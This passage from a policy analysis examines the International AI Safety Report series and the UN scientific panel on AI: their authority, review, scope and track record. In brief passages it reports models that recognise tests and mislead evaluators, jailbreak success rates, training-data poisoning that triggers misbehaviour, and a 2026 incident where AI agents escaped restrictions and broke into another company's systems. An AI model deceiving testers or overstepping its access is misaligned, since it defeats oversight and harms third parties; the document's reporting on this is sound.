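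Neutrality also made the report less useful in places. The writers decline to discuss how regulation might affect the speed of development, or to assess the overall effects of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. They do point out that a developer can't recall such a model if it turns out to be dangerous, but that many more people can look for its faults. An official deciding whether to restrict open-source models would have wanted the writers to weigh these points, and they could have done so without recommending a decision.

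### Choosing risks as the subject

A report can avoid recommendations and still influence policy through its choice of topics. The interim report has more than 20 pages on 13 risks and no comparable section on benefits. It even includes some malicious uses that, on the evidence available, "may currently not be serious risks at all". It has about three pages on loss of control, which hardly anyone thought existing systems could cause, and about one on environmental damage. An official who reads about 13 dangers, and finds no estimate of how much delay would harm patients or schools, may well end up favouring tighter control.

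The governments at Bletchley Park had asked for a report on capabilities and risks before Bengio recruited any writers. Its focus on risks does not make it a campaign against AI, though readers need to look elsewhere for the benefits. Ten of the 13 risks are fairly ordinary, such as scams, bias, job losses and copyright infringement. The sections on biological weapons and hacking gave opponents of regulation some of their best material, which suggests that the report was not meant to frighten ministers.

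The reply is mostly convincing. Commissioning a report on risks does express the view that those risks deserve official attention, but the governments expressed it openly, and it leaves the choice of response to them. The objection is still right that nobody can work out from the interim report whether a particular precaution is worth its drawbacks, because the report covers only one side of that comparison.

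### Claims of authority

The interim report says twice that "for the first time in history" a report had brought together experts nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN to provide a shared scientific basis for decisions about the safety of general-purpose AI. The claim is true largely because it is so specific. Governments had been nominating experts to assess climate science for decades.

The official edition looks very much like a government document, but it carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any government that supported it. The UK government published it in a numbered departmental research series under Crown copyright, which only shows who owns the text. Michelle Donelan, the UK's technology secretary, and Lee Jong-Ho, South Korea's science minister, wrote forewords, and Lee called the report "a convergence of knowledge from experts across 30 countries".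 Readers who see the ministers' forewords and a list of 30 countries might think that the countries agreed with what followed.

The report's opinions are also hard to attribute, since the disclaimer covers Bengio and the other contributors too. According to the executive summary, the experts writing it "collectively had full discretion over its content", although the rules gave Bengio the final decision. In his foreword, Bengio welcomed the UK government's agreement that the scientists should have "complete independence". The findings are more credible because no ministry edited them, but no ministry has to stand by them either. The report's authority therefore comes almost entirely from how it was produced.

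The *Science* paper could rely on its authors' reputations. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yao have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Daniel Kahneman, who died shortly before publication, was a Nobel laureate known for his work on human judgement. The historian Yuval Noah Harari is famous outside universities, but not for technical research on AI.

The version published in *Science* was peer reviewed, unlike the October preprint. But referees could not confirm that a third is the right share of a research budget, because that is a judgement about priorities. An official who cites the paper for this figure is relying on the judgement of the 25 people who signed it.

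### The record to December 2026

Few statements in either document were specific enough for events to prove them wrong by the end of 2026. The best candidate is the interim report's projection that, if recent trends continued, developers would train some models by the end of 2026 with 40 to 100 times as much computing power as the largest models published in 2023. The report estimated that the computing power used for training had grown about fourfold a year, which would give a 64-fold increase over three years.

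The largest 2023 model with a publicly reported figure was Inflection-2, which took about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. The projection therefore comes to between 4 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶. That is about 50 times the Inflection-2 figure, so the projection looks accurate.

It looks less good with a different baseline. Several companies kept their 2023 figures secret, and if one of them had used five times as much computing power as Inflection-2, Grok 4 would represent only a tenfold increase. The increase could also be larger than it appears, because estimates for recent undisclosed models remain uncertain, as Poleg notes in *Frontier training compute*, and someone may have trained a larger model without saying so.

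The writers also projected that training methods would become 3 to 20 times more efficient. Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen faster than that of any earlier transformative technology. That is consistent with more efficient methods, but cheaper chips and competition between developers also lower prices.

Three other statements in the interim report are easier to deal with:

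- Its writers warned that chip production might not keep up with demand. The amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Supply clearly did not stall, though shortages may still have held it back.
- They said that a few Western countries and China dominated AI development. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If anything, "a few Western countries" was generous to the others.
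- They found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated hacking. By November 2026 this was badly out of date. In a controlled test, GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

The statement about hacking accurately described the evidence available in May 2024, and it included the word "yet". But a minister still relying on it two and a half years later would have been seriously misinformed. More capable AI does not necessarily lead to more damage, however. Data Stewart highlighted in October suggest that the number of cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

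*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science*, stated that investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year. At that rate, the cost of the largest training run would have risen nearly 40-fold between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and July 2026. Poleg estimates in *The price of the frontier* that it rose roughly tenfold, or about doubled each year. The estimates are rough, but the gap is large enough to suggest that growth in spending slowed.

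The claim about cash reserves, which appears in both documents, remains largely untested. A note in the *Science* paper compares Alphabet's $113.8 billion in cash and similar assets with the cost of GPT-4, which it puts at $50 million for training and more than $100 million for the whole process. A thousandfold increase on the larger figure would have used most of Alphabet's money, while a tenfold increase would have used about 1% of it.

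"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" did better on autonomous systems. It said that companies were shifting their focus to AI that can act and pursue goals on its own, and that AI systems could be "replicated by the millions". Stewart reports an estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist, although this is an upper bound and assumes that they run on cheap models. The Firefox test also supports the paper's remark that AI was making progress in hacking. It is weaker evidence for the paper's concern about losing control, since the model was doing what the researchers had asked.

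The best-known prediction in "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" is that AI may outperform people within "the current decade or the next", which means by the end of 2039. Even if that doesn't happen, the prediction will be hard to call wrong, because the paper only asked readers to take the possibility seriously.

Eight or nine statements that were not chosen at random can't show which kind of document predicts the future better. Many of them describe the present or contain a "may" or an "if", and they are not independent of one another, since the two groups shared authors and sources. The check is also not fully independent of the projection, because the interim report took much of its data on computing power from Epoch AI, which had a researcher in the writing group and also supplied nearly all the later figures. If Epoch AI has consistently underestimated the models that companies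 keep secret, the projection and the check could both be wrong in the same direction. A fair comparison would need dozens of dated predictions from each kind of document, worded so that they could be proved wrong.

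## The full reports of 2025 and 2026

Bengio had ended the interim report with a list of improvements for the next edition, which the UK government planned for the last quarter of 2024. That edition came out slightly late, on 29 January 2025, as the *International AI Safety Report*, in time for an AI summit in Paris. Two shorter "Key Updates" followed in October and November 2025. The second full edition appeared in February 2026, before a summit in India.

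The contributor lists and contents pages of the three editions show what changed:

| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with a nominee | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Other nominating bodies | EU, UN | EU, UN, OECD | EU, UN, OECD |
| Writers, including leads | 17 | 30 | 33 |
| Senior advisers | 26 | 32 | 24 |
| Companies reviewing | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| Other organisations consulted | 5 | 19 | 30 |
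| Risks with their own section | 13 | 13 | 8 |
| Section of differing views | yes | no | no |

### Who joined in 2025

The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* lists 96 experts including Bengio, 20 more than the interim report. Only one of the 20 additional places went to a nominee, Jerry Sheehan of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Bengio filled the other 19, so the share of contributors chosen by governments and international bodies fell from 42% to 34%.

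Only 33 of the experts were nominees, but the publicity implied that all of them were. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) describes "96 international experts nominated by 30 countries, the UN, EU, and OECD". In the UK government's press release for the launch, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, officials likewise wrote of 100 experts "put forward by 30 countries" and three international bodies. Officials also called the report "the global handbook on AI safety" and said that more than 30 countries had mandated it, including China and the United States.

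### Companies and civil society as reviewers

Bengio's team kept companies out in 2024 to avoid conflicts of interest. For the January 2025 edition, it invited comments from 14 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. OpenAI was not on the list, although the writers discuss its models at length. OpenAI was among the 18 companies that reviewed the 2026 edition. Zhipu was not, and no other Chinese developer took its place.

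On the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) web page, officials say there was "no industry or government influence over the content". They also say that the Chair and writers considered all feedback, including industry's, and included it "where needed". The two statements can't both be quite right, because any comment the writers accepted influenced the text. The officials presumably mean that nobody outside the writing team could insist on a change.

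That is a real safeguard, but readers can't check how well it worked without seeing the comments. The published report wouldn't show whether a company had corrected a wrong number or persuaded the writers to cut an embarrassing sentence.

The full report changed one figure that companies are well placed to check. The interim report had estimated that, if trends continued, the largest training runs of 2026 would use 40 to 100 times as much computing power as those of 2023. The full report raised the estimate to roughly 100 times. Nobody outside the process can tell whether a company prompted the change.

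The consultation of civil society improved more clearly. The interim report's five outside organisations were all British. The 2026 list has 30, including the African Centre for Technology Studies and groups from New Zealand, Israel, Turkey and Switzerland. It also includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, which is not civil society in the usual sense. Five of the 30 were reviewing a report that their own staff had helped to write: the Alan Turing Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and SaferAI.

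### Printed disagreement

Neither full edition has a section for differing views like the one in the interim report. The rules also let panel members dissent in a footnote, which is easy to overlook in a document of more than 200 pages.

Ciarán Seoighe, who made both objections printed in 2024, stayed on the panel and helped explain the January 2025 edition to the press. He may have been happier with the new text. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’*, he said that industry and government groups had given feedback but that the point was to focus on the risks. He also thought there was still time to regulate AI without stifling innovation.

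A less cheerful possibility is that panel members settled their disagreements in private because they had to promote the report at home. According to the UK government's list of panel members for the *International AI Safety Report*, updated in July 2025, the panel "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries".

### The Secretariat's temporary home

In January 2025 the UK government promised to keep providing the Secretariat until the participating countries agreed on "a suitable long-term international home". It expected discussions at the UN and among national AI safety institutes to inform the choice. Bengio would stay on as Chair for 2025.

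A year later Bengio was still Chair, and the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report still described the Secretariat as based in the UK AI Security Institute. Some of the work had moved to Mila, the institute he founded, which supplied five of the 14 Secretariat staff listed in 2026, up from two of ten. This spreads the cost and reduces the UK's control over the process, but it also puts more of the staff close to the Chair they are supposed to advise.

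The published rules weren't updated for the second edition either, although the UK government had written most of them for the first report only and promised to review them before any others. The government's web page on the panel and procedures for the *International AI Safety Report* was last updated in July 2025, when work on the second edition was under way. The update log lists new members but no new rules. The page still includes the rule that panel members can have dissenting views noted, so the old arrangements seem to have carried over without a published decision.

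The 2025 and 2026 reports describe the neutrality rule a little more loosely than the UK government did in 2024. The rule excludes all policy recommendations, whereas both reports say only that they don't recommend "specific" policies. In other respects, they are more even-handed than the interim report, whose conclusion appealed to the precautionary principle. Both full reports instead describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may be unprepared when the harm comes.

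### The Key Updates

The January 2025 edition covered evidence up to 5 December 2024 and was out of date before it was published. OpenAI had by then shared test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model on several hard tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio added a note at the front asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the writers finished. He admitted that, until recently, he had thought one of the results was out of reach.

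The Key Updates were meant to address this. In the foreword to the first, *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), Bengio conceded that the field was "moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". The update covered new capabilities and what they meant for a few risks. Models trained to reason step by step had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The best systems had a 50% success rate on software tasks that would take a person over two hours, up from 18 minutes a year earlier. A few laboratory studies had also found models that recognised when researchers were testing them and gave misleading answers.

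A month later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update*, turned to safeguards:

- Attackers who had ten tries at getting round a model's protections still succeeded about half the time, though the rate was falling.
- As few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could make a model misbehave when it received particular prompts.
- At least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, more than twice as many as a year earlier.
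- Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had strengthened the protections on new models, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

The last item shows why updates are useful. The interim report of May 2024 found no strong evidence that current systems posed a biological weapons risk, and an official who relied on that finding in late 2025 would have missed an important change. However, the evidence for the new protections came from the three companies themselves, as the asterisks beside the references indicate.

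The updates also had a lighter review than the full editions. The first lists 18 writers and five outside people who gave support or comments, and the second lists 13 writers and three outsiders. Both list the panel and the senior advisers, but neither lists any reviewers from companies or civil society. A lighter review is reasonable for texts this short, but the updates were not especially fast. Bengio wrote that significant changes could happen within months or even weeks, and his first update came more than eight months after the edition it updated.

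### Layers of review in 2026

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a more structured review for the second edition:

1. Outside specialists read early drafts. They are probably the 71 people whom the acknowledgements call "informal reviewers", among them Miles Brundage and Markus Anderljung, who had led coalition papers.
2. The panel, the senior advisers, the companies and the civil society organisations read a consolidated draft.
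3. The writers and the Chair considered the comments and used them "where appropriate".

This looks similar to the IPCC's first two rounds of review, but the AI report's description of its process doesn't mention an open call for reviewers, independent review editors or published replies to reviewers. More people could now point out mistakes, but the writers still decided which objections were valid.

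The contributor list also states that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the panel nor the report endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. This statement was not in the January 2025 edition, but the same wording had already appeared in both Key Updates.

The sentence protects the nominees, because someone whose government opposes regulation can correct a chapter on safeguards without appearing to support the safeguards. It also means the report can claim less support from the panel, since the 29 countries whose nominees could offer corrections have not agreed to anything. Bengio and colleagues claim more in the executive summary, where they credit over 100 "independent experts", including the nominees, with guiding the report, though many of the nominees on the July 2025 list worked for ministries or public agencies. The new edition names only the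 countries and organisations that nominated someone, so readers have to go to a website for the nominees' names.

### The United States declines

The United States had a nominee for the first two editions. By July 2025, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce, had replaced Saif Khan in that role. The Second Key Update in November still counted 30 countries. The February 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, has 29 because the United States declined to back it. Bengio confirmed this when it was published, saying that the Americans had commented on earlier versions but would not sign the final one.

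Readers could easily miss the change because Bengio and colleagues refer to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations", which sounds similar to the previous year's 30 countries. The wording is accurate, since 29 countries and three organisations make 32.

The administration's reason is unclear, but the refusal fits its general policy. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the United States strongly opposed all multilateral AI governance at a UN Security Council debate in September 2025. A year later its position had not softened. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts President Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of even China's leader, Xi Jinping.

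The refusal probably had little effect on the text. The panel lost one of its 33 readers. At least nine of the 24 senior advisers worked at American institutions, as did several of the writers, and Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the draft. American delegates could have delayed the report or insisted on cuts if it had needed line-by-line approval, but they had no such power under Bengio's rules.

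The political loss was greater. Most leading AI developers are American, so the US government is better placed than any other to make them accept outside tests or report accidents, but it now has nobody on the panel to bring it the findings. A ministry in Kenya or Chile can learn from the report what the models might do, but it has very little power over the companies that build them.

Government nominations gave the report only limited authority. Nominating an expert took a government little effort and committed it to nothing, so it could also leave easily. Even a full set of nominees did not guarantee that governments would pay attention. The first full edition was supposed to inform the Paris summit, but "that didn't happen", according to *2025 AI Safety Report*, a set of seminar slides from Victoria University of Wellington (Knott, 2025). If this one academic is right, the report failed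 to inform the summit even though the US had a nominee at the time and the UK government was advertising the report's mandate.

China and 28 other countries stayed, and their nominations suggest that they find the report useful even without American support. The 2026 edition may also suit them better than the last one because it has a new section on societal resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand, recover from or adapt to harms from AI. A government can work on resilience without controlling any AI developer.

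The United States could have stayed and had its objections printed under its nominee's name, which would have shown readers which findings it disputed. Because it left, readers can't tell whether it objected to a paragraph, a chapter or the whole idea of an international report.

### Only "emerging risks"

The 2026 edition has sections on eight risks, down from 13. Bengio and colleagues now concentrate on "emerging risks", which they define as those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. According to a footnote, the previous edition also covered issues "such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". The 2026 edition also dropped the sections on market concentration and the global divide in AI research and development, which the footnote doesn't mention. The six dropped sections had taken up nearly 40 pages. The one new section covers risks to human autonomy.

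In his foreword, Bengio says he narrowed the scope after "extensive consultation". He argues that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement other efforts, including the UN Panel. The writers also point to the declaration governments issued at Bletchley Park, which emphasised risks at the frontier but also recognised wider concerns such as fairness and privacy.

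The argument about uncertainty is good, because many lawyers can advise a minister on copyright, but far fewer people can say whether a new model might help make a pathogen. Relying on the UN Panel was riskier, because the General Assembly had appointed its members only that month. But the panel's preliminary report came out in July and included environmental questions and human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio co-chairs the panel, so he was in a good position to divide up the work.

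However, the definition doesn't explain all the choices. The section on AI-generated content and criminal activity stayed, although Bengio and colleagues had reported in the Second Key Update that people who make AI-generated images of child sexual abuse mostly use modified versions of freely downloadable models. This terrible harm doesn't require the most advanced systems. The report also kept unreliable answers as a topic but dropped biased ones, though the previous edition had listed both among the well-established harms.

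Market concentration is a strange omission given the Chair's own concerns. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview about the 2026 edition, he complained that the media and the public pay too little attention to how AI could create monopolies or help politicians hold on to power.

The change also goes against some earlier requests. Seoighe had asked in 2024 for more on human rights assessments, and Bengio had said that the next edition should do more on the "AI Divide". The 2025 edition included a section on the divide, but the 2026 edition dropped it. The Indian technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, did not criticise the new scope in his foreword to the 2026 edition, but the dropped section was the one closest to his concern. He wrote that for India and the Global South AI safety is closely tied to inclusion, and he called fair access to computing power and data essential.

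Bengio used the narrower focus to give more specific scenarios and forecasts in the 2026 edition, drawing on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. Forecasts are one way to quantify disagreements that the interim report had left vague.

### Why the reports are on arXiv

All three editions and the two Key Updates are also on arXiv, where the coalition papers appeared. The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), was posted there only in December 2024, seven months after publication. The Seoul summit was long over by then, so the posting was clearly meant for readers other than its delegates.

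The arXiv version was probably meant for other researchers, who search arXiv, cite from it and post their own papers there. The UK government reached officials separately, by publishing the executive summary of the January 2025 edition in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, the official UN languages besides English. The series later moved to its own website. Bengio needed both audiences, because ministers would soon lose interest in a synthesis that scientists ignored.

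The arXiv record for the 2026 edition lists 92 authors, which is the sum of Bengio, his two advisers, the 33 writers, the 24 senior advisers and one nominee for each of the 32 countries and organisations. The panel members, who gave "technical feedback only", therefore seem to count as authors. Two of the coalition papers had also credited their reviewers as authors.

The posting is also surprising because arXiv had by then begun to require prior peer review for review articles in computer science. The 2026 edition is effectively a review article, and in February arXiv accepted it under Computers and Society, a computer science category, with a UK government report number. It is unclear whether the moderators considered the report's own review process sufficient or made an exception for an official document. Volunteers with a similar text but no government backing could not count on being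 accepted.

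## The United Nations panel, 2025 to 2026

When the second full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026, the series still had no permanent home. The UK government had expected discussions at the UN to help lead to one. Instead, the UN set up its own assessment body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose members elected Bengio as one of two co-chairs. The panel has a much clearer mandate from governments than the UK's report had, but governments have less access to its drafts.

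### Who should control the text

Governments are more likely to accept a scientific report if they have power over it, but that power gives everyone else a reason to doubt the report.

Pouget and colleagues, in a 2024 paper from the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford, proposed avoiding the problem by having two bodies. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, summarises their idea. The UN would bring governments together to build consensus on broad policy questions, though this might be slow. Another organisation would rely on academics to assess the extreme risks of powerful AI more quickly, and would pass its findings to the UN. The drawback is that governments could accept the slower report, which they helped produce, and ignore the faster one.

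In April 2025, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, proposed a single body with a scientific half and a political half. An expert committee of 15 to 20 people, none with direct ties to industry or government, would write the annual report and include every credible position. A council of 40 states would then review it:

- Any one state could add a footnote of dissent.
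- Two-thirds of the council could change the wording.
- The council would approve the final text by consensus if possible, and otherwise by a two-thirds vote.

If all 40 states vote, 27 of them can delete a sentence the experts wrote, however good the evidence for it is. For example, they could delete a finding that outside testers had discovered dangerous abilities that developers' own tests missed. A single government can't delete a sentence by itself, though it might be able to in an IPCC plenary. In the UK's process, even a unanimous panel of nominees can't delete one, because Bengio has the final say.

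Morse and colleagues argue that support from states would win the report more publicity and more influence on policy. They compare the footnotes to the reservations that states attach to treaties, and point out that the General Assembly already requires a two-thirds majority for its most important decisions. Voting is also quicker than reaching consensus, which matters for a yearly report.

The footnotes are a good idea, since readers would learn who objects and the sentence would stay in the report. Voting on the wording is harder to defend, because 27 governments can't decide what a test found the way they can decide what a treaty means. The approval rule is also flawed, because 14 states could threaten to withhold approval from the whole report to bargain for changes they lacked the votes to impose.

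Governments were negotiating the real panel at the time. An advisory body convened by the UN Secretary-General had recommended one, and governments accepted the idea in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. Costa Rica and Spain then led the talks on the details, which The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls an "arduous process". Their March 2025 draft had two tiers, an advisory committee of 40 people and an expert committee of 20, but the final version has only one tier.

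In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke writes that the main argument was over the panel's independence from governments. Oweke had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. The bloc wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance, and a bigger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

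### What the resolution allows

The richer countries largely got their way. The General Assembly adopted the rules by consensus on 26 August 2025 as resolution A/RES/79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Its main provisions are these:

- The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and so represent no government or employer.
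- No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN.
- Candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest, whether financial, professional or personal, and members must go on doing so after their appointment.
- The panel produces one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, plus thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary.
- It deals only with non-military AI.

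Governments can neither approve nor change the text. The resolution includes no such step, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* adds that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The co-chairs may brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views, but the panel does not have to act on them.

Governments have some influence over the panel's future. They appoint its members, and the resolution provides secretariat support only "within existing resources", so the panel depends partly on voluntary donations. The General Assembly may also decide in its 2027–28 session whether to continue the arrangement. If the panel annoyed enough governments, it could lose its mandate even if they had no control over what it published.

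The resolution gives much less detail on how members should work than the UK's 33 paragraphs. It gives them no right to publish a dissenting view and doesn't require their disclosures of interest to be public. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text out of expediency. The UN Panel's members have to write their own rules of procedure, whereas member states decide those of the IPCC.

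### The vote of 12 February 2026

The UN took applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600, from over 140 countries. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 people, 19 women and 21 men. They come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany.

The General Assembly normally makes such appointments without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote.

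The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. According to the Associated Press, she added that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and criticized "the non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the panel.

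The complaint about overreach doesn't fit the panel well, since the panel can't regulate anything. The United States had also let the resolution pass by consensus six months earlier. But the panel presents its report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN forum that the same resolution created. A government that wants no international rules on AI has some reason to object to a body that supplies evidence for discussing them.

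The complaint about the selection is stronger. Guterres said that three UN bodies had independently reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That does not explain why these 40 were chosen over more than 2,500 others. The Office also coordinates the panel's secretariat, so it helped choose the people it now works for. Still, the UN held an open call, whereas Bengio appointed the AI Safety Report's writers without one.

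Ukraine supported the panel and joined the European Union's statement welcoming it, but abstained in the Assembly's vote on the list of members because of one of them, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine couldn't vote against him alone. Its representative said that Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a managing role at a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised serious concerns about a potential conflict of interest. As a candidate, Neznamov had to disclose any such interest, but the disclosures aren't public, so outsiders can't tell what he declared or how the UN dealt with it.

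Most replies to the United States were about who gets a say. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, regretted the vote and asked that developing countries be fairly included in shaping AI governance. Mexico praised the balance of the list. Spain argued that AI needs governance frameworks "that no State can build by itself".

The British representative made the most practical suggestion, urging the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. In February 2024, the UK government had published such procedures for its own report, and they let outsiders see how much power the Chair had.

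### A report in a month and a half

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. They needed something to present at the first Global Dialogue, which opened in Geneva on 6 July. They published their preliminary report on 1 July, and Ressa said at the launch that they wrote it in "about a month and a half", according to the United Nations transcript.

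The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. Three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing, and nine rapporteurs came from UN bodies such as UNESCO. The drafting staff answered to the panel's members on content, to protect the members' independence. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinated the secretariat, although Oweke reports that member states had been unwilling to give that office the job.

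The panel mentions no outside review of its preliminary report, which it calls a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", so that consultation comes after publication. The 2026 AI Safety Report went to companies, civil society groups and other outside readers before publication. The UK's report is therefore the better choice for an official who wants the more carefully checked document, even though the General Assembly backs the UN's.

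The two documents also differ in the role of company employees, who comment on drafts of the AI Safety Report but help write the UN Panel's document. By Oweke's count, four of the Panel's 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology firms.

Ressa told reporters that the report was "the minimum we all agree on". But its disclaimer says that "no member is expected to endorse every single point", and the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably meaning "unanimous"). This implies that they did not agree on everything. The disclaimer has the same purpose and the same drawback as the authorship notes on the coalition papers of 2020 and 2023.

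The members also cover much more than the AI Safety Report now does, including benefits, jobs, the environment, human rights and children. Bengio had dropped several such subjects from the 2026 AI Safety Report. One passage describes machine translation for Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into insecticides.

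The two reports overlap on other subjects. The UN Panel's central idea, the "evidence dilemma", comes from the 2026 edition of the AI Safety Report, which it cites. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a closed discussion in July at which participants saw views of AI risk converging, partly because of these two reports. A minister should not count the reports as two independent opinions, since they share a chair and one cites the other.

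### Recommendations by another name

At the launch, the co-chairs refused several times to recommend anything. When asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to test new models, Bengio said that recommendations would politicise its work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. An AFP reporter objected that the IPCC had spent years describing climate change and that this hadn't worked. Bengio replied that mixing truth with preferences distorts the truth, and that the Global Dialogue exists to discuss what people want.

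In the text, the members are less strict about avoiding advice than their co-chairs. They call platforms for dialogue between AI developers, governments and scientists "critical", and describe a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for hosting it. That may well be true, but it is advice from a body that the UN created. They also explain what "a balanced approach to AI governance" would include. At the launch, Ressa said the report's strongest directional claim was that governance should shift from moderating content to the design of the systems that spread it.

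These lapses are about as mild as those in the 2024 interim report, but they show how hard it is to write 40 pages on governance problems without hinting at solutions.

### How critics and governments received it

The most thorough criticism appeared a week after the launch. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) accept that they have no evidence of capture, but object that readers cannot check for it. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but does not disclose how much each gave or on what conditions, and it publishes no declarations of members' interests. The European Medicines Agency, by comparison, has a searchable database of its experts' declarations.

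They also object that the panel is supposed to record disagreement as well as consensus, but mostly smoothed the disagreement over. Ressa's account of the drafting supports them. She said that 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", and that the result was the minimum level of their concern. Requiring agreement protects readers from the most alarming claims, but it also hides how far apart the members are.

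Other points in the critique are weaker. Tucker and colleagues say the report covers existing harms thinly compared with catastrophic risk, but several of its seven domains are about existing harms. They also say it is unclear whether governments can filter what the panel publishes, but the resolution gives governments no power to do so. They are right, however, that nobody explains how the panel chose its priorities.

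Dignum made this criticism as a former member of the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Tech Policy Press, which published it, has itself received money from the Omidyar Network, as an editor's note discloses. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, criticized the UN more than the panel.

Governments were more polite. In Geneva, the EU stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline, while the United States sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Tanner and colleagues summarise the views of participants, who were mostly positive. Several thought the report had moved the UN's discussion beyond helping poorer countries build capacity and into safety. Others found the Geneva discussion abstract. They also noted that the panel has a three-year term, but the Dialogue to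 which it reports is mandated to meet only once more, in May 2027.

### The September brief

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. It is about an incident that summer in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI got round their restrictions and broke into another company's systems. The brief draws on disclosures by the two companies, an independent investigation by the evaluation group METR, and wider research.

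The panel produced the brief within about two months of the incident, much faster than the first Key Update to the AI Safety Report. Working this quickly meant less checking. The panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version" to be corrected later, and did not mention any outside reviewers in its announcement. It promised to keep earlier versions available, which will let readers see what changed. The brief also came out at a good time to reach world leaders, who were in New York that week for the General Assembly.

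The members did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and they presented methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments to consider. The press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), is more dramatic. It says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" and quotes a member, Qinghua Lu, saying that "we need to" adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones. Within a day, UN News had reported the panel's options as a call for stronger safeguards, as Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) shows.

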